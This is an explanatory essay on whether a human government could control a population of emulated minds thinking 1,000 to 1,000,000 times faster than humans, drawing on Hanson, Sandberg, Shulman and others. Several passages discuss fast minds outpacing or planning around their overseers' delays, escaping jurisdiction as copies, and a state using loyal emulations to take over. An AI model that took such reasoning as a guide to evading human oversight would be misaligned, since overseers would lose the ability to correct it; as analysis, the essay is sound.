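# Can a government control a territory where emulated minds think a thousand to a million times faster than humans?

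## Emulated minds, subjective time and what it means to control a territory

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain's owner would. Nobody has yet made one of a human being, but economists, philosophers and computer scientists have written about the idea for decades, partly because an emulation would not have to think at human speed. They discuss speeds from a thousand to a million times that of a biological brain. During a human official's one-hour meeting, an emulation would live through about six weeks at the lower speed and more than a century at the higher. If a large population of such minds lived within a state's borders, its human government would have to rule people who could plan, quarrel and reorganise many times while it was still discussing them. Whether it could do so depends a good deal on what "control"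 means, and on what a "territory" is when the inhabitants are software.

### What an emulation is

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the basic method as scanning the structure of a brain in detail and then building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They take the word "emulation" from computer science. In their usage, an emulation reproduces both a system's outward results and the internal causal process behind them, while a simulation reproduces only the results.

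Sandberg and Bostrom define emulation formally. A system has a state x(t), which changes by a rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once the states of the two systems are matched one to one. Brains probably can't be emulated in this strict sense, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs no longer agree. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors stay below the natural noise of a living brain. An emulation of a judge would then not hand down exactly the rulings the judge would have given, but its rulings would stay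 within the range expected of that judge.

A modeller could emulate a brain from a list of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes, without understanding how the brain works as a whole. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares the job to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing why the program works. A government that ruled emulations would therefore be ruling recognisable people with human motives, and what it knows about governing humans would still be of some use. But officials could hold the complete file of a person and still be unable to read that person's intentions from it.

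People could copy an emulation, save it and restart it later, and run it on a faster or slower machine, just as they can with a program. Each of these abilities is relevant to government.

To copy an emulation, an operator reads out its state and writes it into blank hardware. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. The copy already has the original's education and memories, so nobody has to raise or train it, and Hanson expected that the population could grow as fast as factories made new hardware, provided someone paid. He also saw that the law would have trouble deciding which copies to punish when one commits a crime. He tentatively suggested that a court could hold all of them responsible and let them insure against one another's fines.

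A saved state is a stored copy of an emulation at one moment. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy run by emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that they could afford to save one at least every five minutes of their own time. If an accident or an enemy then destroys the running emulation, it loses only its experiences since the last save. Whoever holds the saved state can also use it to replace a living emulation that has changed with its earlier self. In a comment on Hanson's blog post *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), the researcher Carl Shulman proposed regular "reversion" of this kind to keep a workforce loyal. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, extends the idea to a whole community, where the builder of a virtual world could program it to reset, inhabitants included, whenever a different leader or religion began to prevail. He finds this disturbing but adds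 that the same method could protect human rights.

The question of control only arises if emulations work, so this section assumes that they do. Much of the argument doesn't depend on whether they are conscious. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that an emulation that felt nothing would still have to act just as if it felt, and such an emulation could break the law just as quickly. Consciousness does matter to what a government may do to an emulation. Pausing, deleting and resetting are obvious tools of enforcement, and Shulman's comment adds testing copies to destruction. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) defends a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or on silicon. If emulations are conscious and the principle is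 right, deleting one that has no saved state is killing a person, whereas if they are not conscious, it is much closer to closing a program.

### Subjective time

Call the number of times faster than a biological human an emulation thinks its speed factor, s. Subjective time is time as the emulation lives it, and the conversion is a multiplication:

subjective time = s × clock time

Hanson calls an emulation with s = 1,000 a kilo-em ("em" is his short form of "emulation").

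| Clock time | Subjective time at s = 1,000 | Subjective time at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,740 years |
| 1 week | 19 years | about 19,000 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 1 million years |

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) uses a common illustration of the higher speed, that a mind could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. This is about right, since eight hours at s = 1,000,000 come to 913 subjective years. An emulated president would serve a term of four subjective years in 35 hours of clock time at s = 1,000, and in about two minutes at s = 1,000,000.

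The two columns differ so much that an argument about one may not carry over to the other. At the lower speed, a human cabinet that meets every morning would meet once every 2.7 years of its subjects' time, a little less often than Americans elect a new House of Representatives. At the higher speed, whole civilisations could rise and fall between meetings. Hanson's 2016 forecast, the most detailed picture of such a society, treats the kilo-em as the typical emulation, so the lower speed is its ordinary case. Others have imagined faster emulations. Shulman at one point describes a hundred years of study in eight hours, which implies an s of roughly 110,000.

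None of this would feel fast to the emulations. Sandberg (2018) argues in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change, since people notice speed only by comparing one process with another. A trial with an emulated judge, lawyers and jury would last as many weeks in subjective time as a human trial lasts in ordinary time. Emulations would notice a difference when dealing with something that had not sped up with them. A cup takes just under half a second to fall a metre to the floor, which is seven and a half minutes to an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human and about five days to one running a million times faster. They would wait much longer for a human minister who needs a night's sleep before signing an order.

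### What counts as control

A government has effective control of a territory if it can learn what happens there, decide what to do about it and enforce the decision before the harm is done. In clock time the condition is:

time to know + time to decide + time to enforce < time until the harm

Every term on the left matters, so a government with instant surveillance but a slow legislature may fail as badly as one with a fast legislature but slow surveillance. Sandberg uses "cybernetic gap" for the general problem of a process outrunning the slower system meant to steer it.

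Suppose someone in the territory steals a copy of an emulation and puts it to forced labour. Hanson worried in 1994 that a person who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved duplicates. The police have to discover that the extra copy exists, a court has to find that it is illicit, and somebody has to stop the machine it runs on. Doing all this within a week would be fast by present standards for a human police force. By then the stolen copy would have worked for 19 subjective years at a thousand times human speed, or 19,000 at a million times. The government would have enforced its law, but it would not have had control in any sense that helped the victim.

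A government can meet this condition without a human acting at every step. Sandberg describes Japan's earthquake warning system, in which seismic detectors stop trains before the shock wave reaches them. People decided in advance that trains should stop in an earthquake, so the decision takes almost no time when one happens. Similarly, an airbag controller follows preset rules to determine whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. In both cases, a slow authority can keep up with a fast event because it could describe the event in advance. Crimes and conspiracies among intelligent people are harder to describe in advance, and how widely this method applies is one of the main disputes about fast populations.

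Humans could be safe in a territory that their government does not effectively control. In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, most emulations are much faster than humans and do nearly all the work, while humans live comfortably off growing investments, on the margins of a society they do not run. Many people might accept that. But their safety would depend on others' restraint or interest in secure property, and a government that relies on these does not control the territory. A government could also have full control without keeping humans safe. Shulman sketched a state whose loyal emulations watch its human population so closely that nobody could ever rebel.

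The other weaker aim is a veto, by which humans keep the power to stop everything. Karnofsky notes that even if a virtual world's rulers had locked it against change from within, people outside could still hack, alter or physically destroy the server. This may be the last power that slow humans would lose, but it is crude. Being able to shut the emulations down does not tell humans what they are doing, and it provides only one response to both tax fraud and a coup. If the emulations are conscious, a shutdown may amount to mass killing. A decent government would hardly ever carry one out, so the threat would be a weak way to enforce routine laws such as building codes.

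### Where the territory is

Here, "territory" means the land inside a border and the buildings, power supply and computers on it. Its population is the emulations running on those computers at any given moment.

The territory need not be large. Hanson calculated in 1994 that billions of emulations with bodies about seven millimetres tall could live and work in one high-rise building, if it had enough power and cooling, and his later book describes emulations crowded into a few dense, hot cities. That concentration would make fast minds easy to find. Shulman, writing in 2008, already treated computing hardware as the thing to control, describing a leading nation with "territorial control over a large fraction of all world computing hardware".

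A government can control the buildings that house emulations much more easily than it can confine the emulations themselves. A human usually has to pass a border post to leave a country, but an emulation can travel over an ordinary communication line, or stay at home and send a copy. Once a saved state is on a server abroad, the government can delete every copy within its borders and the person will still exist beyond its reach, perhaps with a grievance against it. Emulations can also act abroad without going there. Hanson imagined brains that stay in one place and operate distant bodies by remote control. Shulman imagined fast emulations that sell music, games and books to foreign customers through a website, while their own data never leaves the building.

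Emulations would have some reason to be wary of crossing borders as data, because they could be stolen on the way. Hanson thought that without strong cryptography many would refuse to go, or would prefer a physical body with a skull rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in. So emulations would probably not spread abroad as freely as pirated films do, but those who wanted to leave could be hard to stop. Hanson accepted that covert copying might continue even under a world government, and in 2016 he still judged that regulating copies would require strong surveillance, which is difficult to manage. A state could therefore have effective control of everything that runs inside its borders but very little control over copies of the same people elsewhere.

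### How the question arose

Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* dealt mainly with wages and population. In a short section on politics, he advised against banishing emulations to space or the seas, because he thought rebellion and war were more common between groups that live apart. A separate territory of fast minds under human rule is close to the arrangement he warned against. In late 2008 he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in blog posts, now collected with guest posts by Shulman and James Miller in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Hanson expected a competitive market in emulations, Shulman thought that a state with loyal emulations might take over the world, and Yudkowsky doubted that fast emulations would put up with human owners "for more than a week of bio time". In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman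 later argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson's 2016 book described in more detail the cities, firms and laws of the society he had sketched in 1994.

In Hanson's scenario, emulations arrive before any other kind of human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes that order less likely than it seemed in 2008. Governing fast emulations is a problem in either order, but if other AI came first, a government would probably have capable AI systems of its own to counter the emulations' speed.

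## What sets the speed of an emulation, and what stays slow

Nobody has run an emulation at a thousand times human speed, so estimates of how fast one could run come from comparing brains with electronics. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares their speed at carrying signals between neurons and at working out when each neuron should fire.

Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. If signal travel time were the only limit, a machine the size of a brain would run faster than the brain by the same ratio, and a smaller machine could run faster still.

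For the second job, a real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, some 10 billion times faster. An emulation loses much of that advantage, because it has to go through many switching cycles to calculate what one neuron does. Hanson supposes that 10,000 cycles are enough:

speed factor = 0.02 s ÷ (10,000 × 1.5 × 10⁻¹² s) ≈ 1.3 million

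Hanson rounds this to a million. The weak point is the figure of 10,000 cycles. He defends it by noting that quite complex parallel programs can run in that many cycles, but nobody has shown that a faithful model of a neuron can. A speedup of a thousand is a much safer estimate, because the same calculation would still give about 1,300 if a neuron needed 10 million cycles.

Hanson adds the condition that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using. Otherwise, owners would run their emulations on slower circuits.

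### Cost, memory and the typical speed

The neurons in a brain all work at once, so an operator can divide the job of emulating them among many processors. Suppose each processor handles 1,000 neurons at human speed. To double the speed, the operator gives each processor 500 neurons and uses twice as many processors. Each hour of clock time then costs twice as much but yields two subjective hours, so the cost per subjective hour stays the same. Hanson expects cost to stay roughly proportional to speed for at least a factor of a million above and below human speed. He calls the speed at which this stops the "top cheap" speed. Below it, the same hardware could run either one emulation at a thousand times human speed (a "kilo-em") or a thousand emulations at human speed, and produce the same amount of thought per day.

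An emulation needs the same amount of memory to store its brain however slowly it runs, so slowing it down saves money only until memory makes up most of the cost. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) illustrates this with two emulations, one running twice as fast as the other. The faster one needs twice as much computing power but the same amount of memory. Using prices at the time, Hanson estimated that the slowest worthwhile speed was between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. His middle estimate was one ten-billionth, at which an emulation would experience about a year over the entire age of the universe.

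Hanson expects most working emulations to run at about a thousand times human speed. Price can't explain this if a subjective hour costs the same over such a wide range of speeds, but job turnover and signal delays can. The economy he forecasts doubles in size every few weeks, and jobs change with it. A 50-year career takes 18 days at s = 1,000 but six months at s = 100, so a slower worker's trade would disappear long before retirement. Much faster emulations would have trouble meeting one another because signals, limited by the speed of light, would take too long to travel between them.

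### How light limits a fast community

Two people can share a virtual room comfortably if a signal can travel from one to the other and back within a human reaction time, about 0.1 seconds. For an emulation, that interval shrinks to 0.1/s seconds of clock time. The greatest comfortable distance is therefore:

distance = speed of light × 0.1 s ÷ (2 × s)

This gives 15 kilometres at s = 1,000, which is Hanson's figure, and 15 metres at s = 1,000,000. People who only want to talk can tolerate more delay, so the table also gives the limit for a two-second round trip. The table's other entry is the subjective wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth.

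| Speed factor | Distance for a 0.1-second round trip | Distance for a two-second round trip | Wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 300,000 km | 0.13 seconds |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 300 km | 2.2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 300 m | 1.5 days |

These distances assume signals travel at the speed of light. They would be half as long at the speed of signals on a circuit board.

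A large city fits in a circle 15 kilometres across, so kilo-ems could meet anyone there without moving their hardware. Faster emulations would have to move their hardware closer together or accept a lag. Hanson expects emulations to settle at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below, and cities may then divide into districts by speed.

At a million times human speed, the community is much smaller. Resch (2024), in *Upload/Download*, reproduces a 2012 essay by the space-settlement activist Keith Henson (not Robin Hanson). Keith Henson starts from the two-second limit and imagines a sphere 300 metres across, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling. A single layer of computers the size of coffee cups covers its surface, 100 per square metre, enough for about 28 million minds. He assumes that each computer draws 20 kilowatts, so the sphere would need around 550 gigawatts,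 roughly the average electricity output of the United States. Every tenfold increase in speed divides the diameter by ten and the surface area by a hundred, so at ten million times human speed only 280,000 minds would fit.

These limits apply to company and conversation. A state can tolerate longer delays, since human governments ruled for centuries by letters that took weeks to arrive. Kilo-ems on opposite sides of the planet would wait two subjective minutes for a reply, which is short enough to run an organisation together. At a million times human speed, the wait would be a day and a half, still shorter than for most historical mail. Light delay would push fast emulations into small, dense settlements, but those settlements could still act together.

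### What faster thinking does not speed up

Hanson expects that even a trip across town would seem very slow to kilo-ems, and that this would encourage very local production and hugely discourage space travel. At a thousand times human speed, a half-hour delivery would take three subjective weeks, and a container ship that needs two weeks to cross the Pacific would arrive after 38 subjective years.

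Faster thinking also doesn't speed up chemical and biological processes, and brain emulation research provides good examples. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the technology's prospects, examines how quickly a superintelligent AI could produce the first human emulation. According to the post, laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. A scientist working at s = 1,000 would wait between 83 and 250 subjective years for each batch. Preparing a brain for scanning takes several more weeks of chemical treatment. Adding workers and microscopes would shorten the scan but not these steps, and the whole sequence would probably take about a year however clever the researchers were.

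The same applies to pouring foundations, building power stations, laying cables and making chips. How much a job gains from fast thinking depends on how much of it is thinking. If thought takes up a share p of the original time and the rest is physical, then:

new time ÷ old time = (1 − p) + p/s

If thinking takes up nine-tenths of a project's time and physical work the rest, the project would take 10.09 per cent of its original time with emulations that think 1,000 times faster than humans, and 10.00 per cent with emulations that think 1,000,000 times faster. The second thousandfold increase saves almost no time because the physical work takes as long as before. A government would therefore have far longer to notice a new power station, which takes physical work to build, than a new conspiracy, which needs little.

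Fast minds would try to shrink that physical share. One way is to use smaller machines, which can move back and forth more quickly. Hanson reckons that a kilo-em would find a body about a millimetre tall natural to control. Workers of that size could assemble small devices at roughly the speed they think, although heavy goods would still move slowly. Another way is to replace experiments with simulation. This is already possible for some questions about neurons, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as in the physical experiment. Better algorithms could reduce that cost a great deal. The list of slow tasks will probably shrink fastest where theories are good enough for simulations to replace experiments.

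### Why speed adds little to growth

Hanson calls it a myth that an economy of people who think a thousand times faster would grow a thousand times faster. A given stock of computers yields the same number of subjective working hours whether it runs a few fast minds or many slow ones. Speeding everyone up without adding hardware therefore means running fewer people, which leaves total labour unchanged.

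He nevertheless expects the economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories would make workers as well as machines, by building hardware to run copies on. Today a firm can build a second factory in a year or two, but new workers take about twenty years to grow up, so machines accumulate faster than people to use them and each extra machine adds less output. In an emulation economy, labour and capital could grow together. Stronger competition and the greater importance of computers would also speed up growth. Hanson derives his figure of a few weeks both from the time today's factories would need to produce their own mass in goods and from how much growth sped up between the foraging, farming and industrial eras.

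Neither method is very reliable. Three eras are too few to predict a fourth with confidence, and a factory that produces its own mass in weeks still depends on mines, power plants and transport that may take much longer to expand. But even a rough estimate matters. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. Growth would still seem slow to the kilo-ems living in it, because a month is 83 of their years and the economy would grow by less than one per cent per subjective year.

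However, the order of the thinking can matter as well as the total hours. A long proof or a complicated program may need one continuous line of reasoning, which a thousand slow minds can't always divide among themselves. Hanson allows for this when he imagines one programmer, or a few, running at very high speed and devoting a whole subjective lifetime to one piece of software. According to the essay that Resch reproduces, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler went much further and discussed a million years of science and engineering done in one year. Research that depends on experiments could not keep up that pace. Mathematics, software and political planning depend much less on experiments, so speed could matter a great deal in these fields even if it hardly changed the growth rate.

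### How far the technology has got

None of these machines exists. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the research so far. An emulation needs recordings of what neurons do, a map of how they connect, and a model built from both. Researchers have not yet recorded even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain simultaneously while telling each neuron apart. They have complete wiring maps of worms and fruit flies. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show the connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. When that map was released, reviewers had checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

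The most advanced emulation built from a complete brain map is of a fruit fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a model, shown by the San Francisco company Eon Systems in March 2026, in which a replica of 139,255 fly neurons makes a simulated body walk and groom itself. The replica cannot form memories because its connections never change. An emulated person with the same defect could not learn a job or carry out a plot.

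A team at Fudan University has simulated a network with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs) took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain time, or 1/120 of real-time speed. The team had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and gave each neuron several times fewer connections than a real one has. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons attributes the slowness mainly to communication, since the processors spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

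Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 report, thinks the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He calls this estimate optimistic, and says the project could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the first emulation to be a generic human brain assembled from many people's data, without any particular person's memories. Other researchers are trying to learn a brain's behaviour from recordings. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of a human brain on five years of new data, and notes doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Such a model might predict a brain's activity well without reproducing the processes behind it, which would make it a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

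Running a human emulation would be expensive even if somebody could build one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (the data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022), cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times human speed. These calculations are rough, were made with help from an AI model, and depend heavily on how much biological detail an emulation turns out to need. At the central estimate of 20,000 chips each, the 100 million H100-equivalents that the post forecasts worldwide by the end of 2027 could run 5,000 emulations.

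Memory determines the number of chips in this estimate, so on present hardware Hanson's floor for slow minds lies above human speed. Halving the speed of such an emulation would save almost nothing, and running it at five times human speed would cost hardly more than running it at human speed.

### What a factor of 1,000 would require

The limit of five comes from the model updating every neuron once per 100 microseconds of brain time. At five times human speed, the machine has 20 microseconds for each update. The neurons alone take about 11 of these by the post's calculation, and the chips then have to exchange messages. At ten times human speed, the machine would have 10 microseconds, which is less than the neurons alone need.

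At s = 1,000, each update would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. The arithmetic would have to run about a hundred times faster, and a single exchange of messages across a present-day data centre takes about a microsecond, the time allowed for ten updates. Designers would probably have to replace general-purpose GPUs with specialised chips that store each connection next to the circuit that uses it, so that most data never has to travel.

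They may have more room than this suggests, because signals between distant parts of a real brain also take time. Even the fastest nerve fibres listed in *Scales* need about 1.4 milliseconds to carry a signal the length of a brain. At s = 1,000 that becomes 1.4 microseconds, in which an electronic signal travels about 200 metres. A kilo-em's hardware could therefore fill a large building if neighbouring neurons were kept close together. At s = 1,000,000 the distance shrinks to 20 centimetres, so the machine would have to be about as small as a brain.

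Energy may be a harder problem. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to 14 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a brain. If those chips ran an emulation at five times human speed, and power rose in proportion to speed, one kilo-em would use nearly three gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. Keith Henson's undersea minds would need about 140 million times less energy than that per subjective second. Hanson relies on reversible circuits, which lose less energy per operation when they switch more slowly, and expects them to use much less energy than a brain does at the same speed. He still gives about half the volume of his emulation cities to cooling pipes.

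An operator could instead use a simpler model. By some estimates, matching what a brain accomplishes takes about a thousand times less computing power than imitating its biology in detail, and the operator could use the difference to run the emulation faster. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers it plausible that a compressed emulation would respond as the original would for a few seconds. The paper is much less confident that the emulation's beliefs and character would develop as the original's would over months or years, and a kilo-em lives through a year in under nine hours.

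## How a human government's delay grows with the speed of the governed

Noticing a problem, deciding what to do and acting on the decision all take clock time, and the governed live through s times as much subjective time meanwhile:

subjective delay = s × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose the police need 12 hours to discover a fraud, a minister needs six to approve a response, and officers need another six to carry it out. The process takes a day, which is quick for a government. In that time, the fraudsters would have 2.7 subjective years at s = 1,000 and 2,740 years at s = 1,000,000.

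Even if a monitoring program spotted the fraud in one second, the loop would still take 12 hours, which is 1.4 years for fraudsters thinking a thousand times faster than humans. Noticing is probably the easiest stage to speed up, since ministers don't read or argue any faster than they used to. Sandberg points out that surveillance has grown in power even faster than computers have, because it also benefits from better software, more data and more sensors.

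### How much time a plot leaves

How much the delay matters depends on how long the harm takes to arrive. Suppose a harmful plan needs an amount H of subjective time for thinking, arguing and writing software, and then an amount P of clock time for physical steps such as construction. The plotters finish the mental part in H/s of clock time, but the physical part takes as long as it would for anyone. Counting from the moment the plan begins, the government keeps control if:

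time to notice + time to decide + time to act < H/s + P

This condition is an untested illustration. It assumes the plotters finish thinking before they start building. If they did both at once, the government would have less time.

For a plan that needs ten subjective years of thought, the government would have this long to complete its loop:

| Plan | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of thought, then 30 days of construction | about 34 days | 30 days and 5 minutes |
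| Ten years of thought, purely digital harm | 3.7 days | 5 minutes |

In both rows, the government loses about three and a half days because of the higher speed. That is about a tenth of its time if the plotters have to build something, and nearly all of its time if the harm is purely digital.

Ten years is a generous assumption, since many crimes take less time to plan. A digital plot that needed six subjective months would leave the government 4.4 hours at s = 1,000 and 16 seconds at s = 1,000,000.

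The condition also gives the highest speed at which a government could keep control. If its loop takes less time than the physical steps, it can stop the plan however fast the plotters think. Otherwise, the limit is:

highest speed factor = H ÷ (length of the loop − P)

For the purely digital ten-year plan, a government that takes a month to notice, decide and act could control people who think up to about 120 times faster than humans. The limit would rise to about 3,650 times if the government took a day, and to about 88,000 times if it took an hour. A well-prepared human government might therefore manage emulations at a thousand times human speed some of the time. To control emulations at a million times human speed, it would have to notice, decide and act within about five minutes.

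Digital harm is also harder to notice. Construction involves deliveries, workers and a bigger electricity bill, but a digital plot may produce no visible sign until the damage begins.

### Statutes, court orders and decrees

For a rough comparison, suppose a government needs six months to pass a statute, two days to obtain an urgent court order and six hours to issue an emergency decree. Real times vary widely.

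| Decision | Assumed clock time | Subjective time at s = 1,000 | Subjective time at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency decree | 6 hours | 250 days | 685 years |
| Urgent court order | 2 days | 5.5 years | 5,500 years |
| Statute | 6 months | 500 years | 500,000 years |

A new statute would come too late to stop even the plan with 30 days of construction. A court order could stop that plan at either speed. Against the digital plan at s = 1,000, the government would have 1.7 days in total to notice the plan and enforce a court order, or 3.4 days if it used a decree. At s = 1,000,000, the digital plan would be complete before officials finished drafting the decree.

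Agreements between states take longer still. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) estimate that states typically need "years or decades" to devise and implement well-considered international norms. Ten years of negotiation would be 10,000 subjective years for emulated minds that think a thousand times faster than humans. They recommend governance that can change constitutions quickly and impose global rules much faster than states now conclude treaties. They also warn that governments in a hurry may pass badly designed regulation.

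The paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates that danger by replaying the twentieth century at ten times its speed. In that version, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The real crisis lasted about 13 days, which kilo-ems would experience as 35 years.

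The same paper points out that if technology speeds up tenfold and people do not, it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. By the same reasoning, officials governing kilo-ems would in effect be awake for one minute a day, and those governing emulations a million times faster than humans would be awake for about 22 seconds a year.

In a nuclear war, leaders may have to decide within minutes. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for a telephone call between leaders. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes five minutes, the same time that the digital plot leaves at s = 1,000,000. In five minutes, leaders can do little more than choose an action planned in advance, which Sandberg calls a "cached" action.

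### Acting on old information

Delay can also make a government do the wrong thing. Sandberg compares this to steering a boat. If the helmsman reacts too slowly, each correction comes after the boat has begun to swing back, and the boat sways from side to side. In control theory, a delay has the same effect as looking at the system less often.

Suppose that a kilo-em economy goes through a boom and a slump every four subjective years, or 35 hours of clock time. A human central bank that took 17 and a half hours to respond to a slump would cut interest rates at the height of the next boom, which would do more damage than doing nothing. If the economy ran a million times faster than a human one, the cycle would last about two minutes.

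Societies usually cope with different speeds of change by governing in layers. Constitutions change slowly, laws somewhat faster, and policies, norms and fashions faster still. Sandberg argues that this works only while each layer can observe and correct the faster ones. He suggests that a break between layers may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial products. For kilo-ems, which think a thousand times faster than humans, a human statute that took six months to pass would take 500 subjective years, longer than the United States Constitution has existed. In the meantime, the emulations would face what Sandberg calls a "policy vacuum", a situation that demands action but has no policy, and would presumably make their own rules.

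He distinguishes the cybernetic gap, in which the controller is too slow to steer, from an "ethical gap", in which people are too slow to decide what the fast system should aim for. Better sensors and automatic responses can narrow the cybernetic gap, but they help much less with the ethical gap because people still have to work out what they want. If emulations invented a new kind of family or contract, a program could report it within a second, but a human parliament might need months to decide whether to allow it.

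Faster computers can't remove every delay either. However quickly a program can analyse evidence, an official who acts before it arrives is guessing. Evidence may also become scarcer, because a conversation moves at the pace of its slowest participant, which gives fast minds a reason to talk mainly to one another. Sandberg was writing mostly about computers, which don't deliberately evade their regulators, and he set aside faster-than-human minds when he asked how far governance could speed up. Emulations could study their government's delays and plan around them, so his analysis probably understates how hard they would be to govern.

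A government could instead reduce s. Sandberg notes that regulators can impose speed limits, as some have proposed for stock markets to curb high-frequency trading. If the law held emulations to ten times human speed, the digital ten-year plan would take a year, which would give the government time to respond with a statute. Enforcing such a limit depends on control over the hardware.

### The slow-motion comparison

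The AI researcher Andrew Critch explains the danger of fast AI by showing people a slow-motion film of passengers barely moving on a station platform. He asks them to imagine AI systems that spend a year thinking and acting ten million times faster than humans. Critch argues that people would seem like plants or rocks to such systems, and that a digital civilisation might take as little care of us as we take of plants. The film slows its passengers by a factor of a hundred at most, so it understates even the thousandfold difference between a kilo-em and a human. A kilo-em would wait about 83 subjective minutes for a minister to finish a five-second sentence.

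Critics reply that a mind that thinks a thousand times faster can't necessarily do a thousand times as much. Machines are hard to speed up, since a drone that flew a hundred times faster would need 10,000 times the kinetic energy. Plotters who need human help have to wait for humans to answer. The writer Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading existing research and thinking about it, because the answer depends on experiments.

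Critch's comparison fits plans in which P, in the condition for control, is close to zero. Fraud, data theft and political conspiracy among emulations are plans of this kind, and a human government would be nearly motionless while they unfolded. The critics are right about plans in which P is large. In the plan that requires 30 days of construction, the government would have 30 days even if the plotters were infinitely fast.

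But the critics' point is less reassuring than it sounds, because plotters could spend subjective years searching for a plan with few physical steps. At s = 1,000, 30 days of construction would also give them another 82 subjective years to think. Suppose they need one subjective month, or 44 minutes of clock time, to find a way around a government order. If officers take two hours to carry out the order, the plotters could change their arrangements twice before anyone arrives. Slow construction would therefore give the government time to seize a half-built power station, but the people behind it might already have moved to other computers.

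### Governing by sailing ship

Governments have ruled across long delays before. *A Fast Ship from Salem* (Ruppert, 2015) traces how news of the first fighting of the American Revolution reached London. British troops and colonists fought at Lexington and Concord, near Boston, on 19 April 1775. The British commander, General Gage, sent his report five days later on a heavily loaded cargo ship. The colonists sent sworn statements from 97 people on a fast schooner without cargo, which left four days after Gage's ship.

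The schooner won easily. Its captain reached London on 29 May, and the colonists' account appeared in a newspaper the next day. The government had to announce that it had heard nothing from its own officers. Gage's report reached the responsible minister on 10 June, and he replied about three weeks later. King George III declared the colonies to be in rebellion in *By the King, a Proclamation, For suppressing Rebellion and Sedition*, which the Massachusetts Historical Society dates to 23 August.

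The table shows how quickly, in clock time, a human government would have to act for the governed to experience these same delays. Like the condition for control, this comparison is only an illustration.

| Event in 1775 | Delay after the fighting | Equivalent at s = 1,000 | Equivalent at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colonists' account reaches London | 40 days | 58 minutes | 3.5 seconds |
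| Gage's report reaches the minister | 52 days | 75 minutes | 4.5 seconds |
| The King declares a rebellion | 126 days | 3 hours | 11 seconds |

For kilo-ems, an hour's delay by a human official would be like waiting six weeks for a letter. If they revolted, a human government that heard within an hour and outlawed the revolt within three would seem to them about as prompt as Britain was in responding to the American revolt in 1775.

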